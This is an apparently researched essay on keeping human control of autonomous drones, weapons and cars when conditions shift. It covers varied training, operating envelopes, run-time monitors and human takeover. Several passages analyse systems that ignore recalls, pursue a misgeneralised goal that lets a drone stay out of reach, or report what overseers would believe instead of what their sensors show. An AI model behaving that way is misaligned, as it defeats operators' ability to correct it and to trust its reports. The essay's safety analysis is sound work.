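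Adaptation also takes time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) shows that performance often drops after a sudden change and then recovers as the system relearns, though some systems never recover fully. Operators have to manage the system while its performance is reduced. A drone they understood before take-off may also behave differently an hour later, which makes the tracing condition harder to meet.

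### Putting orders into the varied environments

These methods improve responsiveness only if the reward depends on orders. To train for it, a developer can make orders one of the things that vary. For each simulated flight, the simulator draws the weather and other settings as before. It also draws a schedule of orders, c, which might contain a recall after three minutes, a newly closed area, a correction to the route, or nothing at all. The current order becomes part of what the drone observes. The reward counts photographs only while the drone is keeping to its orders, and after a recall only a prompt return earns anything. With domain randomisation, the objective is then

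max_π Σ_e Σ_c p(e) · p(c) · V(π, e, c)

Multiplying p(e) by p(c) makes the orders independent of the conditions. A recall is then as likely on a smoky flight as on a clear one, so software that waits for a clear picture before obeying loses reward. The developer should also include late orders, repeated orders and a failing link, so that the drone practices what to do when it receives no signal.

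Orders also need to be common enough to affect the result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze, so a mouse that runs to that corner earns almost as much as one that looks for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce return under the right one. Let α now stand for the share of distinguishing environments in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the other environments and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average return is at most α below the best. Real training stops within some ε of the best average return. If α ≤ ε, training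 may therefore accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

A flight with a recall is a distinguishing environment for a drone that has learned only to photograph tanks. If one training flight in a thousand contains a recall, ignoring every recall lowers the average return by at most 0.001, so a developer who accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best could accept that drone.

Minimising the largest regret closes this gap in theory. A drone that ignores recalls has high regret in flights that contain them, so the adversary will supply more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in use, for any mixture of the environments that the simulator can produce. The proof assumes that the policy can identify which environment it is in, and the guarantee weakens when it can't. In their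 maze experiments, domain randomisation needed distinguishing environments to make up roughly 1 to 10 per cent of training, and regret-based methods usually needed fewer. The experiments measured whether the mouse pursued the intended goal. This is closer to responsiveness than a plain task score is, but it doesn't show whether the mouse would obey an order to stop.

The theorem also assumes that the developer can train in distinguishing environments and reward the right behaviour there. Recalls meet both requirements fairly easily, since a developer can insert one into any simulated flight and check whether the drone came back. Compliance with an instruction such as "don't get in the fire crew's way" is much harder to score. Researchers have also designed methods for training systems to accept shutdown, but even those have to work in conditions not included in training.

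If all this succeeds, the drones come closer to tracking their operators' reasons, but the tracing condition still requires someone who knows what p(e) and p(c) leave out.

### What a low failure rate in training guarantees

Suppose the drones fail on 0.1 per cent of their training flights. Let f(e) be the failure rate in environment e, p(e) the frequency of that environment in training and q(e) its frequency in use. If no environment is more than k times as frequent in use as in training, then q(e) ≤ k · p(e) for every e, and

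failure rate in use = Σ_e q(e) · f(e) ≤ k · Σ_e p(e) · f(e) = k × failure rate in training

If storms make up 1 per cent of training flights but 50 per cent of flights in use, then k = 50 and the failure rate in use is at most 5 per cent. The rate would reach 5 per cent if every training failure happened in a storm, because the drones would then have failed in 10 per cent of storm flights, and half of the flights in use are in storms. If the failures were spread evenly across all weathers, the rate in use would still be 0.1 per cent. The refinery cannot tell from the overall training figure which case it is in.

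The bound assumes that the drones fail as often in a given environment during use as they do in training. The description of an environment must therefore include everything that affects failure. A storm over a burning refinery and a storm over an intact one are different environments. The bound also assumes that 0.1 per cent is the true failure rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below that, a tester needs about 3,000 flights without a failure, and only about 30 of those would be in storms.

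For an environment that is absent from training, p(e) is zero and no value of k is large enough. If training included no smoke, the drones could fail on every flight in smoke without ever having failed in training. Domain randomisation helps by including more environments in training, but each added environment reduces the share of flights left for the others. If the developer divides training equally among a thousand kinds of conditions and the drones then spend the whole fire in one of them, k is 1,000. With a training failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is then 100 per cent, so the drones could still fail on every flight.

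The same arithmetic applies to responsiveness if "failure" means ignoring a recall. Suppose 1 per cent of training flights are in storms and, independently, 2 per cent include a recall. A drone could then ignore every recall in a storm and fail on only 0.02 per cent of its training flights. If a tenth of the flights in use involve a recall in a storm, the drone will ignore its operators on all of that tenth. If half of the training flights had included a recall, the same fault would have caused failures on 0.5 per cent of all training flights, which a tester is much more likely to notice.

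### Why broad robustness requires causal knowledge

The bound treats each environment separately, so it does not account for the possibility that practice in rain helps in smoke. Supporters of varied training argue that software which copes with enough changes must have learned something about how the world works, and that this knowledge will carry over to new environments. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of the first claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

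A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and how strongly. It can therefore predict the result of an intervention, which is a change imposed from outside. Statistics alone often can't do this, because if hot pumps and leaking valves tend to occur together, heat may be causing the leaks, or a third fault may be causing both. Cooling the pump will prevent leaks only in the first case.

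Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision, and treat each distribution shift as an intervention on the environment. They prove that, for almost all such decision problems, anyone who knew the agent's best policy under every shift in a large set could work out the causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its policies still yield an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ.

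The proof works by blending interventions and finding the point where the agent's choice changes. In a simplified case, the drone's software must decide whether to raise an alarm about a valve it cannot see. An alarm scores +1 if the valve is leaking and −1 if it is not, and silence scores 0. The software learns that the pump will overheat with probability m, and that otherwise engineers will fit a new valve that cannot leak. Let r be the probability that an overheated pump makes the valve leak. The expected score of an alarm is

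m(2r − 1) − (1 − m) = 2mr − 1

so the best policy switches from silence to an alarm when m passes 1/(2r). If the software switches at m = 0.625, then r = 0.8. An observer can thus read the effect of heat on the valve from the software's choices, which means that the information was already in its policy.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent must do well under all mixtures of "local" interventions on every variable in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the others. The best policy must depend on the environment, or the agent would have no need to learn about it. The agent also receives a description of the shift. This makes its task easier, so an agent that is not told what has changed needs at least the same knowledge. The original proof also assumes that the decision does not alter the environment, which holds for an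 alarm but not for flying a drone. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since removed that restriction.

Related theorems relax other conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to handle many multi-step goals in one fully observable environment must have learned to predict that environment. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average and allows for agents that see only part of what is happening. He notes that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. This limit matters in smoke, where two different states of the refinery can look identical. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier proofs give the agent an explicit label for its task or surroundings,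 and examines agents that have only their own history to rely on, like a drone in an unexpected fire.

Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the view because it implies that an agent cannot be robust across a wide range of shifts by relying on surface patterns such as the colour of a vest. But it establishes that robustness requires causal knowledge, not that varied training will produce robustness. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that if the training data do not determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and so cannot be robust to all those shifts.

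### When the training data cannot settle the answer

Work on domain adaptation shows how often the data fall short. A learner in this setting has labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from the place of use, like a drone with thousands of photographs marked "crack" or "no crack" and a few hundred unmarked ones from the fire. A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents as the natural starting point, splits the error in use into three parts:

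error in use ≤ error in training + D + λ

Here D measures how different the two sets of photographs are, defined as the largest change from training to use in how often any two of the available classifiers disagree. λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier could achieve across both settings. If a dark line means a crack in training and a blister in the fire, λ is large, because no classifier that sees only the line can be right in both places. A developer can estimate D from unlabelled photographs, but estimating λ requires correct labels for photographs from the fire.

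One popular method reduces D directly by training the feature extractor to keep whatever helps with the task and discard anything that would reveal which setting a picture came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the discarded information may matter. If the refinery drone cannot tell smoke from clear air, it cannot follow an instruction to stay twice as far from people in smoke. Making the two sets of pictures look alike also cannot supply correct answers for situations in which the training data contain none.

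In 2010 Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál proved that neither a small D nor a small λ is enough without the other, even if the correct answer for each picture never changes. A later theorem by Ben-David and Ruth Urner, which appears in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), covers the case where D is zero and one of the available classifiers would make no errors in use. Even then, the number of examples needed to find that classifier may have no limit that depends only on how simple the classifiers are.

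An extreme case shows why. Suppose the software can choose between two rules, "every line is a crack" and "every line is a blister". The training photographs come from a million different lines, half of them cracks. In use, only half of those lines appear, and they are either all cracks or all blisters. One of the rules is perfect in use, and no line is more than twice as frequent there as in training. But the software can tell which rule is right only by finding a line that appears in both its labelled photographs from training and its unlabelled photographs from use. With 300 of each, it will probably find none. The density-ratio bound does not help, because each rule is wrong half the time in training, and doubling that only limits the error in use to 100 per cent.

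These results concern competence in the worst case. They show that no method succeeds in every world that fits the assumptions. Varied training could still work at a particular refinery, where cracks and blisters may look clearly different. But supporters of the view need some reason to think that the training environments and the real one share the structure that matters, and a large number of training environments is not enough by itself.

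### Knowing causes and obeying people

If the training succeeds, the drones will have an accurate causal model of the refinery and can predict what a recall will lead to. Whether they comply depends on their goal. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any goal that depends on the variables in the model. A drone could therefore use the same knowledge equally well to return safely through smoke or to stay out of reach.

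Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that the causal-model theorem takes the agent's goal as given. They prove that if two goals require the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that accepts any capable agent may produce an agent with the wrong goal. More flights of the same kind do not help, because both goals are equally consistent with them.

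Their main result concerns a system's answers to questions, which matter to an operator who depends on a drone to tell her what is below it. In one of their examples, a person receives the same laser measurements as a drone but cannot interpret them, so the drone may know much more about the objects around it. Suppose the refinery's drones learned to answer "Is anyone in the yard?" from people who marked each answer right or wrong and never made a mistake in clear air. A drone could have earned full marks either by reporting what its own sensors indicated or by reporting what the people would conclude from their screens. In smoke, the people see an empty grey yard. A drone that learned to report their conclusions tells the operator that the yard is empty, even if its heat camera has picked out the staff.

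Friedl and colleagues show that this can happen, but they do not estimate how likely it is. Supporters of varied training can still reply that developers could add environments where the two goals lead to different behaviour. The developer could simulate smoke, place people in the yard and reward the drone for reporting them, since the simulator records where they are even when the screens are grey. The developer could add recalls in smoke just as easily. An adversary that maximises regret could then combine smoke, wind and a failing link in ways that no developer had imagined, but it could not cover the landing markers with foam unless someone had given the simulator a setting for foam.

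## The view that control comes from limits on where a system is used

Supporters of limits on use accept that training cannot include a change nobody has thought of. They argue that people can keep control by deciding in advance where, when, for how long and against what a system may act, and by making it stop outside those limits. Wood defends this view for weapons, on the condition that the people who set the limits know the system's weaknesses.

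The argument is that someone who writes an operating envelope needs to list only the conditions in which the system has worked, and can forbid everything else, whereas a developer who relies on varied training has to list everything that might go wrong. If the refinery allows its drones to land only where they can detect all their markers, the same rule stops them from landing when the markers are hidden by foam, snow or a parked lorry, and the refinery does not have to predict any of these.

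The earlier bound on failure rates, k times the rate in training, gave no protection in environments left out of training. An envelope keeps the system out of such environments. Suppose 90 per cent of the training flights took place in clear air, and the refinery now flies only in clear air, with the same mix of winds, routes and loads as on those flights. Each permitted environment is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as frequent in use as in training, so a failure rate of 0.1 per cent in training becomes at most about 0.11 per cent in use. The same holds for ignored recalls, provided that recalls are as common in use as in training.

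Limits also help with tracing, because somebody has to write and approve them. If a shift supervisor has signed a sheet with the limits "daylight, no smoke, wind below eight metres per second", he can hardly claim afterwards that he thought the drones could fly in any weather.

### Operating envelopes on the road

The car industry calls an operating envelope an operational design domain. According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, it typically covers the road's structure, other road users, obstacles, environmental conditions, and how the car is expected to interact with its driver and with pedestrians. Outside the envelope, a human driver is responsible.

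UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, sets rules for cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the speed limit from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer must declare any further conditions that its system needs.

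The regulation also requires the car to ask the driver to take over when it is about to leave its envelope. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs roughly another 160 to stop at that rate. If the driver does not respond, then unless the car slows down earlier, it drives itself for more than half a kilometre after the request, including through any thick fog that begins 200 metres ahead.

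### Limits on what a system ought to do

Residents may have good reasons not to want a self-driving car on their street, even if the car is able to drive there. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a moral operating envelope that is meant to take account of such reasons.

To define the limits on where a system is used, designers first describe the things and relationships in the setting. They then look for the moral reasons that apply there by studying earlier cases, interviewing people and holding workshops. These reasons can conflict. For an automated car, they include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. For software that scores video interviews, an employer may want less discrimination, while applicants may care about how they present themselves.

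Aviation has several ways to enforce the physical part of the envelope. Geofencing keeps an aircraft out of areas marked on a map, route planning can account for the risk to people below, and flight-envelope protection blocks pilot commands that would take an aircraft outside its operating limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the moral part the hardest to enforce. Designers could try to guarantee that certain outcomes are unlikely, but the guarantees may not hold in the real world. The moral boundary also stays blurred because moral considerations are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. The researchers conclude that people, not the software, must decide when to depart from the boundary, and that people may decide not to use the system at all.

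At the refinery, a geofence around the first-aid post would stop the drones from filming injured staff there, but it would not stop them from filming someone who collapses beside a tank. The fire crew might want that person filmed so they can find him, but he might not want to be filmed. No one can settle this by drawing a line on a map before the fire, which weakens the claim that limits set in advance are enough.

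### Limits on weapons

For weapons, the usual limits are on the type of target, the area and the duration of use. Limiting the type of target restricts a weapon to things it can recognise reliably, such as radar transmitters or missiles in flight. Some supporters of these limits would rule out people as targets. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people and a rule restricting them to military objectives, but governments meeting in Geneva have given themselves two more years to work on proposals.

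Limits on area and duration matter because a commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date. Suppose that an unexpected change, such as a family driving into the area, happens on average once every ten hours and is equally likely at any moment. The probability of at least one such change during a mission of T hours is

1 − e^(−T/10)

which is about 5 per cent for half an hour and 63 per cent for ten hours. The commander does not have to predict the change. She only has to keep the mission short enough that one is unlikely before somebody looks again.

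The United States has written this approach into military policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, as well as weapons that attack only the targets an operator has chosen. It does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or mines. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. This requires responsiveness, because the standard is what people intended rather than how many targets the weapon hits.

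Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. Before troops receive a weapon that needs senior approval, three senior officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its incoming data and how people use it. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

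Officials approve a weapon for particular uses. A modified version needs two new reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. For example, a weapon approved for use at sea would presumably need new reviews before the navy adapted it for use in a city.

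The directive allows large exceptions to the senior review, however. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The review is also not required for weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are objects rather than people. A battery like the Patriots of 2003, defending a base, would probably fall into this group, even though the aircraft it targets may have people inside. Weapons in this group still have to meet the directive's testing rules.

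The first version of the directive dates from 2012, and the department reissued it in 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that its core had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the new text showed the department was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

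The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the President signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again by 3 September, 90 days later, and to review it every year. It is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", and separately defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon could therefore be robust if it kept fighting effectively outside those conditions, whereas supporters of limits want it to stop there. Whoever revises the directive will have to decide whether a weapon should continue or stop when it reaches that boundary.

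The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that discovered a fault in new conditions could warn the military, but it could not disable the weapons without approval.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definitions affect oversight because a weapon that attacks only targets chosen by an operator is exempt from the senior review. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting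 Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine that raises a possible need for "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Someone must also notice when conditions have moved beyond a limit. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned a separate set of guidelines and covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But uncertainty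 about monitoring would be just as serious for a weapon whose approval depends on where troops use it.

### Making the system stop at the limit

A written limit cannot stop a drone from crossing it in mid-flight. Run-time assurance enforces limits on a system whose main software is too complicated to verify. At the refinery it would have four parts. The complex controller is the learned flight software, which navigates around the tanks and frames the photographs. The simple controller is a short handwritten program that makes the drone climb to forty metres, fly straight to the landing pad and descend. Engineers can check it thoroughly because it does so little. A monitor reads a few measurements many times a second, and a switching rule uses them to determine which controller flies the drone.

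The switch has to happen before the drone breaks a limit. A state is "recoverable" if the simple controller could take over there and keep the drone within its limits until it lands. At each check, the monitor calculates every state the drone could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller does. If all of them are recoverable, the complex controller stays in control. If even one is not, the simple controller takes over immediately, while the drone is still in a recoverable state. So a drone that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. This is true even if the complex controller is badly trained or has learned the wrong goal, as long as the measurements are accurate and the monitor's calculation includes everything that could really happen.

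The refinery might use three rules, with invented numbers:

| Rule | What the monitor measures | When the simple controller takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Wind limit | Wind speed at the drone | It reaches 8 metres per second |
| Link-loss timer | Time since the last valid signal | It reaches 10 seconds |
| Return rule | Remaining flight time t and distance home d | t ≤ d / (12 − w) + 60 |

In the return rule, 12 is the drone's airspeed in metres per second, and w is the strongest headwind the engineers plan for. Against that headwind, the drone covers 12 − w metres of ground each second on the way home and then has sixty seconds left for landing. With w = 8, a drone 600 metres away needs 600/4 = 150 seconds to get back, so it must turn round when 210 seconds of flight remain.

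The engineers can also connect the recall order directly to the monitor. This bypasses the learned software, so the drone obeys even if training taught it to do so only when it had a clear picture. If the link is down and the recall never arrives, the timer sends the drone home after ten seconds. In either case the drone takes no photographs on the way home, so the refinery gives up competence for responsiveness.

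### Objections

An envelope contains only the conditions that someone thought to include. None of the three rules covers smoke, so on the afternoon of the fire, a drone with a full battery and a working link could fly low over the staff in a light wind without triggering any of them. Supporters can reply that the engineers should write limits on what the drone must be able to see, instead of listing the things that might block its view. For example, a rule could let the drone continue only while it can recognise three tanks whose positions it knows. The drone could not continue if smoke, fog, a dirty lens or something nobody had listed kept it from recognising them.

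This reply works for changes that affect something the monitor measures. If the drone can still recognise the tanks through thin smoke but not the staff in their greyed vests, the rule does not help. Recognising tanks may also require learned software, and then the monitor is no longer simple and could make the same mistakes as the controller it checks. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but its value depends on how well it works in the new conditions.

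Conditions can also change after the drone has turned back. Suppose it turns for home at 600 metres with 210 seconds of flight left, and the fire then draws in air that raises the headwind to 10 metres per second. The drone then covers 2 metres of ground per second, so it travels 420 metres and comes down 180 metres short of its pad. The engineers could plan for w = 10 from the start, which means turning back with 360 seconds left. That shortens the inspection by 150 seconds, an eighth of a twenty-minute battery, on any flight to that distance. But if the headwind reaches 12, the drone makes no progress, however early it turns. For a missile, the whole margin may have to be applied before launch, since it may have no safe way to stop in flight.

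The fallback can be dangerous in the new conditions. The simple controller's straight route home may pass through the column of hot air above the pump, and foam may cover the landing markers. The controller's simplicity helped engineers check it on an intact site, but did not make its route safe in a fire. A car that stops in its lane to minimise risk may also be in danger if fog hides it from the traffic behind.

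One answer is to prepare several fallbacks, each with fewer requirements than the one before. A drone that cannot return could fly to a second landing site upwind, and one that cannot reach that site could descend where it is, if the ground below is clear. The simple controller then needs its own operating envelope, wider than the complex controller's. No sequence of fallbacks is safe everywhere, but the refinery can refuse to launch a drone on any route that would take it out of reach of a usable fallback. It can check this before take-off for the hazards it knows about.

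An adversary can deliberately push a system outside its operating limits. Someone who wanted to leave the refinery without drone coverage could jam the radio for ten seconds, which would send all twelve drones home. A false satellite-navigation signal could instead make a monitor register a drone as still above a tank when it was over the yard. U.S. Department of Defense policy recognizes this kind of interference. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure and requires tests against countermeasures. Tests can cover the methods that testers know, but an enemy has good reason to look for others.

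For a civilian drone, returning home when the link fails is usually sensible, and a jammer can at worst prevent an inspection. In war, the same rule would let an enemy stop every attack with a jammer, so armies have a strong motive to drop it. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover that distance in 25 seconds. The software is still limited to a small area and a short time, but an operator who sees a child run towards the target during those seconds may be unable to call the drone off.

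Finally, narrow limits make a system less useful, often most of all when conditions change. The plant manager most wants pictures during a fire, which is when the envelope keeps the drones on the ground. The Department of Defense similarly says in its directive that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. Supporters reply that an envelope can grow with testing. The refinery could fly its drones through artificial smoke, measure how they behave and respond to recalls, and approve them for light smoke if the results are good. Until then, it could allow a smaller task, such as photographing the tanks with a heat camera from upwind and outside the fence.

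The plant manager may not be able to wait that long. She could waive the smoke limit for one flight, as the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. If she knows what tests the engineers have done and accepts that others may blame her for the result, a person is still responsible for the flight. But the limit no longer restricts the drone. Once the drone enters the smoke, control depends on whether the operators can see what it is doing and stop it.

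## The view that control rests on a person who can step in

A plant manager who waives the smoke limit is relying on her operators. Supporters of human supervision would say she always was, because a person can handle a change that neither the training nor the operating envelope covers. If an operator sees on camera that foam has covered the landing markers, she can land the drones on the road outside the fence, even though nobody trained her for foam or wrote a rule about it.

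She can also change the goal for a reason that no designer put into the software. If a firefighter goes missing, she can abandon the inspection and send all twelve drones to look for him. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises human factors, the study of how people work with machines, for treating variation in people's performance as a liability to remove or control. It argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without that variation.

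Whether this view holds depends on what the person can do and understand. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on NATO research to list six dimensions of human control. A person needs freedom to choose among the possible actions, a way to change the system's behaviour, and time to use it. She also needs to understand both the situation and the system, and be able to predict what the system will do. All six are matters of degree. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons use "nominal human control" for arrangements in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy, has little influence, and may take the blame when something goes wrong.

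The most defensible version of this view is that a supervisor with authority, information and time is the general remedy for changes nobody foresaw. Authority is easy to grant on paper. Research on supervisors and drivers mostly concerns information and time, along with the skill to use them.

### The hard cases that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are the easy and frequent ones. They leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes the rare and difficult work of handling abnormal conditions.

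Doing the easy part of the job also kept the operator in practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching a screen may have become a beginner again. When she takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, and she needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

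Better automation leaves the operator with even less practice at stepping in. Suppose a refinery operator oversees twenty flights a day and one in a hundred needs her help, so she gets practice every five working days on average. If improved training of the system reduces that to one in ten thousand, she gets practice once every 500 working days, or about every two years.

An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once can use only the little information she can see at that moment. Continuous watching doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers add alarms for this reason,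 but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A drone in a rising wind leans further and runs its motors harder, so it stays still on the operator's screen. When the motors reach their limit, it is suddenly too late for the operator to help. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than get worse gradually in a way that supervisors might miss.

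Her paper is a short argument built on earlier studies, and it does not estimate how often any of this happens. It also predates systems that learn their behaviour from data. But its reasoning does not depend on how engineers built the automation, and it applies well to distribution shift. The refinery's drones would hand over control in the fire because it was unlike anything in their training, and their operators would not have practised for it either.

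### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of how quickly a person can step in come from cars. In many experiments, a driver sits in a simulated self-driving car, often reading or watching a film, until the car asks for help or an obstacle appears. Takeover time runs from that moment until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 mean takeover times. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels about 98 metres. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a sixty-second countdown.

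Comparisons within the same studies show what made drivers faster or slower:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available rather than shorter | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device rather than not | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic rather than none | +0.49 seconds |
| Request expected rather than unexpected | −0.54 seconds |
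| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound rather than by a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, expected requests and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The finding that drivers take over faster on the second attempt matters most when conditions change, because a driver who meets an unfamiliar problem is making a first attempt.

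A slow takeover is not always a bad one, because drivers with more time may use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that it had examined takeover time and not takeover quality. They added that it used averages, whereas collisions come from the outliers.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and make the same point about slow drivers. In one experiment they cite, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, older drivers who had been reading averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. If the older drivers' times followed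 a lognormal distribution, which commonly describes data with such a tail, one driver in a hundred would need more than about 10.3 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 allows a car to start stopping by itself after ten seconds, slightly before those drivers would take over.

Earlier reviewers had reached roughly similar limits. According to Zhang and colleagues, one review concluded that anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that ten seconds was adequate. Liang and colleagues found that very short warnings led to overreactions, while longer ones gave steadier driving and fewer accidents. But warnings that came too early brought no further safety benefit, and drivers could take them for false alarms. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer.

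This depends on the car detecting early enough that it is about to fail, which is hard to guarantee in conditions it was not trained for. If it mistakes a fog bank for open road, it will not request that the driver take over. In some of the experiments, drivers received no request and reacted about half a second more slowly, but they still had a critical event to react to. The meta-analysis cannot show how long a driver takes to notice a fault that comes with neither a request nor a visible event.

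Nearly all the data also come from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, much shorter than the simulator average. Test drivers may well expect trouble more than someone reading a book on the way to work, so the shorter figure is not necessarily reassuring.

These studies measure people, not the competence or responsiveness of the cars.

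### Taking back moral decisions

At the refinery, someone may have to choose between photographing a valve and searching for an injured worker. Researchers have tested whether people take such decisions back from a machine when they should.

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 volunteers supervise simulated firefighting robots, in tasks based on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade uses its real firefighting robot. Each volunteer worked with two robots, one after the other, searching fourteen burning offices for victims in at most fifteen minutes. Decisions included whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from zero to six, from factors such as the temperature and the number of victims. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed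 the rest to the volunteer, who could take over any decision or hand it back.

One robot handed volunteers the decisions it rated above 3.5, and the other handed over only those it rated above 5.0. An earlier survey had suggested that people become uncomfortable with a machine deciding at about 4.2. By that standard, volunteers should have taken back the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that the second robot kept. On average they took back 27 per cent of them, though this varied widely between volunteers. Only 53 per cent of volunteers noticed that the robots behaved differently, although one had handed over 71 per cent of decisions and the other 19 per cent.

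Verhagen and colleagues also scored meaningful human control. They measured five things on a scale from 0 to 1: how far volunteers felt able to exercise control (a), how well they knew the situation (b), how well they understood the robot (c), how appropriately they intervened (d) and how responsible they considered themselves (e). The score was the lowest of the five:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e)

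Taking the minimum means that a strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for a poor understanding of the robot. The average was 51 per cent with the less autonomous robot and 47 per cent with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. Poor understanding of the robot was the most common reason for a low score.

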